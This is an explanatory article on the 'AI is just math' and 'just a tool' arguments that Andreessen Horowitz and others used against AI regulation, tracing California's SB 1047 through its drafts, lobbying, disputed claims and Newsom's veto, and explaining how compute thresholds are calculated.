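# "AI is just math" and "just a tool" as arguments against AI regulation

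## What does it mean to call AI "just math" or "just a tool"?

"AI is just math" and "AI is just a tool" are slogans that investors and technology companies use to argue against laws on artificial intelligence. The argument is roughly that an AI system is a computer program that does arithmetic and nobody should regulate arithmetic, so the law should punish people who use AI to do harm and leave those who build it alone. The best-known proponents are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Their best-known fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI systems.

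The slogans combine several different claims, some of which are true. It is harder to say whether the true ones are reasons to oppose any particular law, and the answer depends partly on what an AI model is.

### Models, weights and thresholds

A *model* is a trained AI program. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, converts text to numbers, multiplies them by very large tables of other numbers, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers in the tables are the model's *weights*, and no programmer chooses them. Training usually starts from random weights. The program predicts the next word in some existing text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights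 hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, programming or chemistry. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* (June 2023), Andreessen fairly described the machinery as "lots of matrix multiplication" and said that anyone can buy a textbook that explains it.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are a count, not a speed. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of word-pieces in the training text. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion word-pieces of text takes about 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used that number as a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a law's duties begin. Lawmakers like such thresholds because a company can work out the figure before training starts, whereas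 nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

Once training ends, the weights are a file, and whoever has the file can run the model and alter it. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can watch for abuse, close an account or change the model. Others publish the file for anyone to download, which makes it an *open-weight* model, and they cannot take it back.

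The *developer* is the company that trains the model. Other firms may build products on top of it, which people then use. The dispute is about where along this chain the law should act. Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to write a thousand convincing letters. *Use-based regulation* targets the swindler. *Model-level regulation* puts duties on the developer, such as testing the model before release, publishing the results or paying for some of the damage. *Who Regulates AI?*, by a16z's policy staff, makes the same distinction and objects to state bills aimed at "how AI models are built" instead of harmful uses.

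### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

The main early text is Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World", which a16z published on its website on 6 June 2023. Fortune covered it the same day (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). Andreessen told Stratechery that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, where demands for regulation were growing.

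Andreessen's essay goes through five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, that its output will ruin society, that it will take all the jobs, that it will make inequality much worse, and that it will help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the fifth. He adds the danger that China gets ahead, which he ranks above all the others. Later debate kept returning to a passage in his answer to the first fear. He writes that AI is "math – code – computers" and that people build, own, use and control it. He says it has no wants or goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

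The same essay that compares AI to a toaster also calls it "quite possibly the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created". It puts AI at least on a par with electricity and microchips, and predicts that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world".

The two halves do not strictly contradict each other. Andreessen holds that AI is extremely intelligent but has no will. He told Stratechery that humans and other animals have a drive to dominate because they came out of four billion years of violent competition, while a machine contains only what its engineers put there. He also ridiculed the idea that a machine could be brilliant at planning and still want nothing but paperclips, on the ground that anything so clever would not have so stupid a goal. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, who said he mostly agreed with Andreessen, asked whether he was separating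 intelligence from motivation in the same way by describing a machine that was cleverer than people but wanted nothing at all. Andreessen replied by comparing his opponents' theory to Marxism, which left the question largely unanswered.

The firm has not disowned the essay. a16z has featured it on its page about AI alongside a much later series, "Big Ideas 2026".

### Who is speaking

A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies and profits if they grow. In January 2026, a16z raised over $15 billion, including $6.75 billion for a fund that backs companies already growing and $1.7 billion for infrastructure (Axios, *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds*, 2026). The firm says the total equals more than 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025 (Reuters, *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup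 investments*, 2026). It holds stakes in two of the largest AI developers, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Hays, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, 2024). It backed 18 AI startups in 2022, according to figures from The Information that TIME cited.

Andreessen has also been on Meta's board for years, which *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) cites against the firm's claim to speak for small companies. Andreessen now also advises the US President as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. Horowitz has advocated for open-weight models in particular. In July 2026 he again defended them as critical for security, innovation and competition, in *Ben Horowitz* (2026), with Jaffee and Puccini. Two other people who will come up again are Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z,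 and Anjney Midha, a former partner there. Midha now runs AMP, a company that aims to widen access to computing power, according to *The Spinodal Moment* (Murawczyk, 2026).

All of them stand to lose money if a law makes AI slower or more expensive to develop. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it does not make the arguments wrong, and some of their opponents also have companies to protect.

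### Five claims in two slogans

The plainest claim, about **what AI is**, is that a model is computation and nothing else. Andreessen writes in his essay that AI is a program like any other, which takes input, processes it and generates output. This description is correct, but it counts against a law only if it shows that the law burdens computation itself, rather than the making and selling of one product that computes. In a March 2024 post that Hays quotes, Andreessen went straight from the description to the conclusion: "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips".

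The second claim is that regulating AI is **futile**. The essay argues that plutonium is hard to get, but AI consists of "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code", and thousands of free courses, papers and videos teach people how to build it. It says only a world government that watched every computer could stop AI from spreading. This argument defeats a law only if what the law covers is as easy to get as the math. That same month, however, Andreessen told Stratechery that there was a massive worldwide shortage of AI chips, and joked that a hostile newborn AI could not take over the world because Nvidia had sold out. He did not think export controls on chips would hold China back for good, since a determined buyer finds another seller, but a process that depends on scarce chips still requires more than math and code.

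The **liberty** argument is that restricting AI restricts what people may know or say. In his essay, Andreessen applies this mostly to speech. He warns against letting "the thought police" decide what AI may say, and predicts that even a narrow restriction will widen, as he thinks happened on social media. He concedes that every country bans some content and that any platform will have some limits. Horowitz focuses on knowledge. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he recalled telling a White House official, "At the core, AI is math". On this view, regulating models means outlawing some mathematics or rationing how much of it people may do. He and Andreessen had already warned in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024), that regulating the technology rather than its applications might end in a ban on some higher mathematics. A duty to test a product before sale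 is very different from a ban on publishing a theorem, so an opponent who makes the liberty argument against a particular bill has to name something that people could no longer learn, publish or say under it, and show that the loss outweighs the protection.

"Just a tool" is mostly a claim about responsibility. Andreessen writes that fire cooks food and burns people, and that we blame the person who lit it. He says he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is not already a crime, and that if a new one turns up, "we ban that use". The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reported that his firm later made much the same argument in its proposals to Congress, that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. This argument defeats a duty on developers only if punishing users is enough. The police would have to catch them, and the developer would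 have to have had no reasonable way to prevent the harm beforehand. Andreessen sees part of the difficulty. He asks whether preventing AI-assisted crime would mean banning AI, and answers that defenders can use AI too.

Some critics reject the premise. Global Voices' *For AI to work for us, it will have to stop pretending* (2026) argues that "tech is not neutral" because particular people design it with particular views of the world. Others accept the premise but conclude that regulation is needed. In a talk quoted in onfocus' *AI and Trust* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier says that AIs have no agency and that people build, train and control them. Andreessen would probably agree, but Schneier adds that those people are mostly for-profit corporations, so regulation should restrict the corporations. Critics of the industry who want more regulation often call AI "just math"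 too, to counter the industry's marketing.

The last claim, **capability**, is that a mere program cannot do what people fear. The essay calls the idea that AI might develop motives of its own and turn on people "a superstitious handwave". When Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen said he would worry if an AI began to build its own chip factories or hired a hitman to kill him. Those would be late signs of danger. The capability claim counts against a law only if there is evidence that models cannot do the specific harm the law addresses and will not become able to while the law is in force. The claim also does not address people misusing AI. The essay grants that AI will make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, none of whom need an AI with motives.

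The claim has persisted despite considerable progress in AI. In August 2026 Casado compared AI's feats in mathematics to those of the best StarCraft player in history, calling them impressive but hard to connect with economic value, according to 华尔街见闻's *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写* (2026), a Chinese account of the firm's podcast. In the same conversation, he and two colleagues admitted that when a company spends ten billion dollars training a model, nobody really knows what will come out.

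### Which claims depend on which

That admission shows why the claim about what AI is cannot settle what AI can do. Every step of training is arithmetic that can be learned from a textbook, but the textbook cannot be used to work out what the finished weights will be able to do. The claim about what AI is can be true while the other four are all false. A company can lock up a file of weights even though the mathematics is public, a safety test need not silence anyone, the developer may deserve part of the blame for an accident, and a system made of arithmetic can black out a city if it controls a power station.

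The futility claim can be true even if the capability claim is false. That would be the worst combination, because models would be dangerous and no law could contain them. The liberty claim doesn't depend on AI being weak either, since someone can think a piece of knowledge is dangerous and still think it wrong for a government to suppress it.

The claim about responsibility is less independent than the others. Blaming the user makes sense as long as a user directs what the model does. If a model does serious harm that no user asked for, blaming only users leaves nobody to punish, and the developer is the nearest person with any control. So the argument that only users should answer for AI depends on part of the capability claim, that models do not act on their own. The capability claim can be true even if the responsibility claim is false, because a weak model with no will of its own can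 still be a defective product that hurts its user.

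## How was the argument used against California's SB 1047?

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It was a clear case of model-level regulation, since it placed duties on the developers of very large models before anyone had misused them. Developers would have had to test their largest models for a short list of catastrophic harms and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. They would not have needed a licence, and the bill set no maximum size for a model, as Wiener (2024) told critics in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

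### What the bill required

A newly trained model fell under the bill only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. No known model qualified in June 2024. The most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that compute, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators. The bill also covered some *fine-tuned* models, which are finished models trained further on new data.

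The bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other equally grave harms. Harm did not count if the model had only given out information that people could get elsewhere.

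Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that described its tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and add safeguards. Every year a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance, and the developer eventually had to hire an outside auditor. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, and it could not punish employees who reported dangers. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

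The bill changed a good deal in the legislature. According to LegiPlex's summary, an early draft required the shutdown capability only until the model had a "positive safety determination". A later draft had a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying that its model had no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the developer had to certify this before training, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly committee agreed that the rule was confusing and removed the exemption in June, so every developer of a covered model had to do the risk assessment.

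The committee also narrowed an exemption for harms that would be about as easy to cause without the model. Its example was an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Under the old wording, the bill might not have applied, because the robot's maker could have stabbed people just as easily without the model.

The table compares the 3 July version, which a16z attacked in detail, with the final version. The July column is based on the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the final column on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

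| | 3 July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute | The same |
| Fine-tuned models covered | A covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, if the fine-tuning also costs over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
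| Yearly statement | To a new Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury | To the Attorney General, with no perjury clause |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |
| Shutdown | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | The same, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

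Most of the changes in the final column date from August. In THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said they addressed the "core concerns from industry leaders". The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, attributes many of them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The changes moved the start of the audits two years earlier but otherwise weakened the bill. A developer that skipped its tests without hurting or endangering anyone would no longer have faced the fine, although the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order it to comply.

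The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. These final tallies come from an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Ghaffary (2024) reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office reported it as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The figures probably differ because members could still add or change votes after the first count.

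### The campaign of summer 2024

The Senate first passed the bill by a wide margin, before most of its opponents had organised. On 19 June, a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm. Midha said that AI models are "no different than databases" and called them "neutral pieces of technology". He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at malicious users instead. He compared holding a developer responsible for what others do with a modified model to holding a carmaker liable for every accident in a car that its driver has altered.

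Midha granted that AI may let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but said their methods, such as phishing and faked video, stay the same. He thought it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, and described safety concerns as largely science fiction. He asked listeners in California to call their Assembly members.

This argument is mostly the claim about responsibility, supported by the claim about capability. The claim about what AI is hardly appears. Midha explained that a floating-point operation is a mathematical operation, but he then compared the operations used in training to the steel used in making a car, which is a measure of size and a poor guide to what the car can do. Andreessen had said that AI restrictions in general regulate mathematics, but Midha did not say this about the bill.

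Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, sent its own letter that same week to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees, according to the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). About 140 startups signed it. They wrote that the blame for misuse belongs to "those who abuse these tools", not to developers, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). They also wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse".

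Wiener replied to both firms on 1 July. He called several of their statements false and complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, though he had approached Y Combinator in 2023. By then Meta and Google were also saying that the rules should target people who exploit AI for harm, not developers, according to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*.

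The bill's critics included well-known scientists such as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, two Stanford computer scientists who also run companies (Fortune, 2024). Fortune also reported the complaint that the bill targeted models themselves. Lovely (2024) reported in The Nation that LeCun asked whether SB 1047 would mean the end of California's technology industry. Li wrote in an op-ed that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers. According to *Lies and deception*, an article Lovely co-wrote attacking a16z's campaign, Li did not disclose in the op-ed that a16z is an investor in her AI company.

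Some of the most prominent of the bill's many opponents relied on one another. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then also opposed it, citing their letter and Li. OpenAI cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter against the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna when it asked for a veto. OpenAI also made its own argument that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", as quoted by Linklaters.

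West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic told Newsom the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found parts "concerning or ambiguous". Elon Musk cautiously supported the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, endorsed it, as did more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. AI developers therefore disagreed about the bill, and some disagreed with their own employers.

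In late August, a16z partner Martin Casado made the most careful version of the capability claim. He told his colleague Sriram Krishnan, in *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, that a robust body of law already covers software and that new rules need evidence of *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. He said lawmakers in the early years of the internet could point to the Morris worm, a program that had knocked out computers, but nobody had shown him a new type of threat four or five years into large language models.

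This is a much better argument than calling the danger science fiction, because we can tell what evidence would count for or against it. The bill already partly addressed it by excluding harms from information available elsewhere. If Casado was right that models add no such risk, the ban on releasing dangerous models would never have stopped a release, but developers would still have faced testing, audits and paperwork, which he considered a serious burden. He also expected uncertainty about liability to stop Meta from publishing its weights, which many startups depend on.

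### Which objections could an amendment answer?

Some of the opponents' complaints were about drafting. They found "reasonable assurance" vague, the perjury clause frightening and the shutdown duty too broad. Lawmakers can fix drafting problems, and they fixed several in August.

Other complaints were about the harm the bill might do. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) predicted damage to innovation, California's economy and American leadership in AI. a16z and OpenAI said similar things. An amendment can reduce such harm by exempting smaller companies or simplifying the duties, but it cannot eliminate it. Whether the remaining harm is acceptable depends on how large the danger from AI is, so Casado's question about evidence is central to the dispute.

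No amendment could have met the objection that the law should apply only to users, because a bill with no duties on developers would not have been SB 1047. Midha called this "the core battle" and rejected the $100 million limit because, he said, it still regulated the model. Casado was still campaigning against the bill after the August amendments. Better drafting was therefore never going to satisfy a16z, though the complaints about drafting may still have been sincere, since people can oppose a bill in principle and also think it badly written.

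### The letter of 2 August

a16z answered Wiener in a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) lists seven objections at the start. The bill would reach startups, create criminal penalties, create new civil liability, hurt California's economy, use vague terms, impose an excessive shutdown duty and favour closed models over open ones. Ramaswamy then argues that it would burden commerce between states unconstitutionally, that it lacks any required connection to California, and that existing law already forbids building bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks.

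Ramaswamy argues in the letter for regulating how AI is used. He complains that the bill would target AI technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct" and writes that American technology law usually starts when a product reaches consumers. He doesn't say that AI is mathematics, that models are neutral, or that catastrophic risks are science fiction. He describes AI as important enough to affect the country's economic growth and security, and says Chinese companies are catching up fast.

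The letter probably differs from the podcast largely because of its audience. The phrase "neutral pieces of technology" might move a founder to phone the Assembly, but it doesn't identify a provision for a senator to amend or a legal question for a judge to decide. This explanation is uncertain because Ramaswamy was a lawyer answering Wiener's letter point by point, and that format would have kept out most slogans anyway. Still, he added constitutional arguments that Wiener's letter had not prompted. If a16z thought that restricting mathematics was a serious legal objection to SB 1047, his reply was an obvious place to raise it.

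### Did the opponents misdescribe the bill?

Lovely accused a16z of "misleading claims and outright lies". The firm did not respond to that article, but Ramaswamy had already answered Wiener on many of the same points. The bill's text settles some of those points, though not always in Wiener's favour.

Until August, the bill required officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so someone who lied to the state could have faced a criminal charge. Y Combinator's letter falsely claimed that founders could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement, which excludes honest mistakes and wrong predictions. Ramaswamy conceded that this was "generally correct", but objected that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk and might be prosecuted for leaving out some remote disaster. By his own account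 of Californian law, however, the crime requires knowledge of the facts, so an officer who honestly overlooked a danger would not have committed it. It was still reasonable to fear that cautious lawyers would pad every certificate with unlikely risks.

Opponents also objected that the bill applied to startups, and Wiener answered by pointing to its $100 million threshold. Ramaswamy wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely exceed it, citing several companies that had raised more than that to pay for training. However, the bill counted the cost of the compute used to train a single model, which is less than a company's funding. Casado had a better reply. He said he worked with several private companies that would soon do training runs of that size, though he admitted that his view was biased. The disagreement was partly about whether a company that spends $100 million on one model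 is still a startup.

Ramaswamy was right that the July text had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, but reaching the compute threshold would still have been expensive. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, fine-tuning at the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $30 million at the same prices. The August amendments added a minimum of $10 million.

The bill's text contradicts two of his other claims. He wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The main duties fell on a "developer", defined as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold, so a startup that made small changes to a downloaded model would not have been a developer. He also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4. That threshold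 applied only to fine-tuned versions of models that were already covered, and none of the three was a fine-tuned version of a covered model.

SB 1047 asked developers for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". Midha had told the firm's listeners that developers would have to prove their models could never do harm, and asked how anyone can prove a negative. In August, Ramaswamy's letter contradicted him by quoting the bill's definition, though Ramaswamy quoted it to complain that it gave too little guidance. The standard may well have been too vague, but that did not make it impossible to meet.

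Critics argued that the kill switch would end open-source AI, because a duty to shut down copies that other people had downloaded would make open release impossible. Wiener said that he had never intended such a duty and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". Ramaswamy correctly noted that the amended text still required the ability to shut down "a covered model", without mentioning who controlled it. But the bill classed even an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, and developers had to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. The final text removed any doubt that the duty covered only models under the developer's control.

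Open-weight developers had a stronger complaint, because the bill made them responsible for taking precautions against dangerous versions of their models that other people might produce with modest fine-tuning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under those conditions, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." A later version of the bill required reasonable care instead of assurance, but guarding against other people's modifications was still difficult in practice.

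Y Combinator argued that the bill would encourage companies to leave California because firms elsewhere would be exempt. Wiener answered that it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was based. Ramaswamy replied that this was not in the bill. The definition of "developer" indeed does not mention California, though Wiener may have been right about how the courts would have read it.

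Wiener also understated the bill's penalties. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue a developer only if it neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill's 3 July version, two days later, allowed fines for violations even if no one had been hurt. The legislature added a harm requirement in August, which an imminent threat could also satisfy.

People outside a16z also made mistakes. The members of Congress wrote that the bill would force companies to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, but it only required companies to consider that guidance. The most alarming false claims, about jail, impossible proofs and every small modification, made the bill sound harsher to people who were unlikely ever to train a covered model. It is harder to establish whether anyone lied, because some of the claims had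 a basis in the bill's text at the time, and the text kept changing.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power rather than by the risk they pose. He wrote that this might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

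Newsom's objection resembles a16z's. Midha had also attacked the compute threshold and wanted lawmakers to focus on high-risk applications. But he feared that the threshold would soon cover too many models, while Newsom feared that it would miss dangerous ones. Newsom's objection can therefore lead to a law that covers more developers. His examples of risky deployment also apply to far more than criminals. They include making critical decisions and handling sensitive data, which hospitals and banks do, so a law based on them could put duties on companies that had harmed nobody.

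Judging a model by where it is deployed also works poorly for the harms the bill covered. A model that can guide someone through making a chemical weapon is dangerous in an ordinary chat window, whatever its owner meant it for. If small models can be dangerous too, that is a reason to add them to the bill, but it doesn't justify leaving large ones untested in the meantime. thezvi similarly complained that the safeguards Newsom rejected mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

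Newsom disagreed with a16z most clearly on timing. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He expressly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, whereas Midha had called the concerns behind the bill "entirely non-existent". Newsom thought that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. He wanted rules based on better evidence about what models can do, and he did not suggest that only users should be held responsible for the damage.

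It is hard to say how much a16z's campaign influenced Newsom. According to Lovely, the firm had hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) later called Casado's part in the fight a "winning crusade". Newsom's veto message doesn't mention mathematics or neutral tools. When he vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and several other academics would lead an analysis of the risks and capabilities of leading AI models.

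## Is regulating an AI model the same as regulating mathematics?

Ramaswamy left mathematics out of his letter to Wiener, but his colleagues kept using the argument. In December 2024, after the veto, *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) listed "attempting to regulate math" among the policies that have failed whenever governments tried them. Horowitz gave the clearest version of the argument in February 2026, in his conversation with The Innermost Loop. He said that AI is math at its core, so a government that regulates models is "just regulating math", and "you're outlawing parts of math or you're saying you can't do enough math".

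Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model is mathematics.
2. So a restriction on models is a restriction on mathematics.
3. A restriction on mathematics either forbids some of it or limits how much of it people may do.
4. Governments should do neither.
5. So governments should not restrict models.

Horowitz did not defend the fourth step at any length, though he did say that restricting knowledge is "a very dangerous idea in general".

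The argument fails because it uses "mathematics" in two senses. A model is mathematics in the sense that a machine runs it by performing calculations. The mathematics that people want to protect from governments is knowledge, such as theorems, proofs and methods. Almost everyone agrees that no government should ban a theorem, but hardly anyone thinks a machine should be exempt from the law because it calculates.

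Supporters of SB 1047 did not dispute the premise that AI is math. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that AI is "not fundamentally different from other computer functions" and that only its applications are new. The committee also called the bill's requirements the bare minimum that Californians should expect.

### Autopilots also calculate

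Restricting a machine that calculates does not mean restricting mathematics. American regulators have to approve an autopilot, which does arithmetic on sensor readings and moves an aircraft's control surfaces, before an airline may fly with it. Stockbrokers must put risk controls on the programs that send orders to an exchange, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews some of the software that reads medical scans or sets insulin doses before a company may sell it. All of these systems are just computation, and after decades of such rules, anyone may still study control theory, publish a new pricing formula or teach a class on image recognition.

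Horowitz could reply that these rules apply to particular uses, such as flying a plane or treating a patient, whereas a language model has no particular use when its developer trains it. That difference is real and may be a reason to regulate general-purpose models later or more lightly. But this argument is about when the law should step in, and it would be just as strong if models involved no mathematics. The older rules also don't fit a16z's preference for punishing misuse, because aviation regulators make the manufacturer show that an autopilot is safe before pilots can use it.

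### What would SB 1047 have forbidden?

Horowitz suggests two ways a law on models might restrict mathematics. The first is that it outlaws "parts of math". The final text of SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), names no theorem, algorithm or model design that anyone would have had to avoid. The bill would have regulated how a company secures its computers, what tests it runs, what it records, and whether it releases the resulting model.

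The ban on dangerous models covered only releasing a model or using it for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to obeying the law. Suppose a company trained a model and found that it could guide an amateur through making nerve gas. The company could have kept the model, continued testing it and published a paper on the mathematics of its training method, but it could not have sold access to the model or used it for other work.

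Open-weight models are a harder case. Releasing one means publishing a file of numbers, so opponents can fairly call a ban on release a restriction on publishing those particular numbers, and American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. But such a ban doesn't restrict mathematical knowledge in the ordinary sense. The numbers come from an industrial process that cost over $100 million, and a reader who downloaded them would learn very little mathematics from them.

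Horowitz's other possibility is a law under which "you can't do enough math". The Assembly committee correctly denied that SB 1047 banned AI above any amount of compute. The bill did put conditions on large computations, since some of its duties applied before training began, but it didn't limit how much compute a company could use once it met those conditions.

Other proposals do set a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute thresholds as the trigger for pausing AI development. Horowitz's description fits such a rule quite well, since a government would be telling companies how much calculation is too much. But whether the rule is a good idea depends on how dangerous models above the threshold are and how much good they would do, not on the fact that training consists of arithmetic.

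### What a compute threshold counts

The usual rule of thumb for the training compute of a language model also appears in guidelines that the European Commission (2025) wrote for developers covered by the EU's AI Act:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are the weights, and *tokens* are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. To process a token, the program multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

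Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 operations, or 6 × 10^25. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the number of operations. The table compares these two cases with a small model that the Commission uses as an example.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Over the EU's 10^25? | Over SB 1047's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
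| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A developer can also calculate the amount of computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the time they run. For example, 30,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, do about 10^26 operations. A computation of that size needs a data centre, a large supply of electricity and many scarce chips, so a government can find out who is doing it. Casado's own article supports this. He says that regulating math always fails, but in the same passage he says that restricting exports of computer chips, on which a compute threshold also depends, has had "limited but likely positive outcomes".

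The Commission's rules about what to count are also hard to describe as limits on mathematics. Developers must count the compute that goes into the finished model, including what they use to generate training text they later discard. They may leave out compute for safety tests, failed experiments with generated text, and exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. A European laboratory can therefore do any amount of calculation in search of a better training algorithm without bringing its next model closer to the threshold.

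These rules answer a question Midha raised in June 2024, when he said nobody knew whether the cost of a model should include earlier training runs, data or researchers' salaries. SB 1047 had already settled part of it, because its $100 million threshold covered only computing power at average cloud prices and excluded salaries and data.

### The Macintosh and the iPhone

In a16z's June 2024 interview, the interviewer told Midha that the bill would apply to models trained on 10^26 operations "per second". Midha correctly described the threshold as a total number of operations when answering. The interviewer then said that by the bill's standards the Macintosh G4, an Apple desktop computer from the 1990s, would have counted as a national security threat. Midha called this "a great historical example".

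Apple advertised the G4 as capable of about a billion operations a second. At that speed, it would take about three billion years to do 10^26 operations.

Total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse because people write both "floating-point operations" and "floating-point operations per second" as "FLOPs". Supporters of thresholds also make this mistake. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as measured in operations per second, just before giving figures that make sense only as totals. The mistake matters more when people argue that old thresholds look silly in hindsight. Computers get faster every year, so a limit on speed that once covered only supercomputers will eventually cover phones. A threshold of 10^26 total operations is different, because nobody will ever reach it by accident while training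 a model on a phone.

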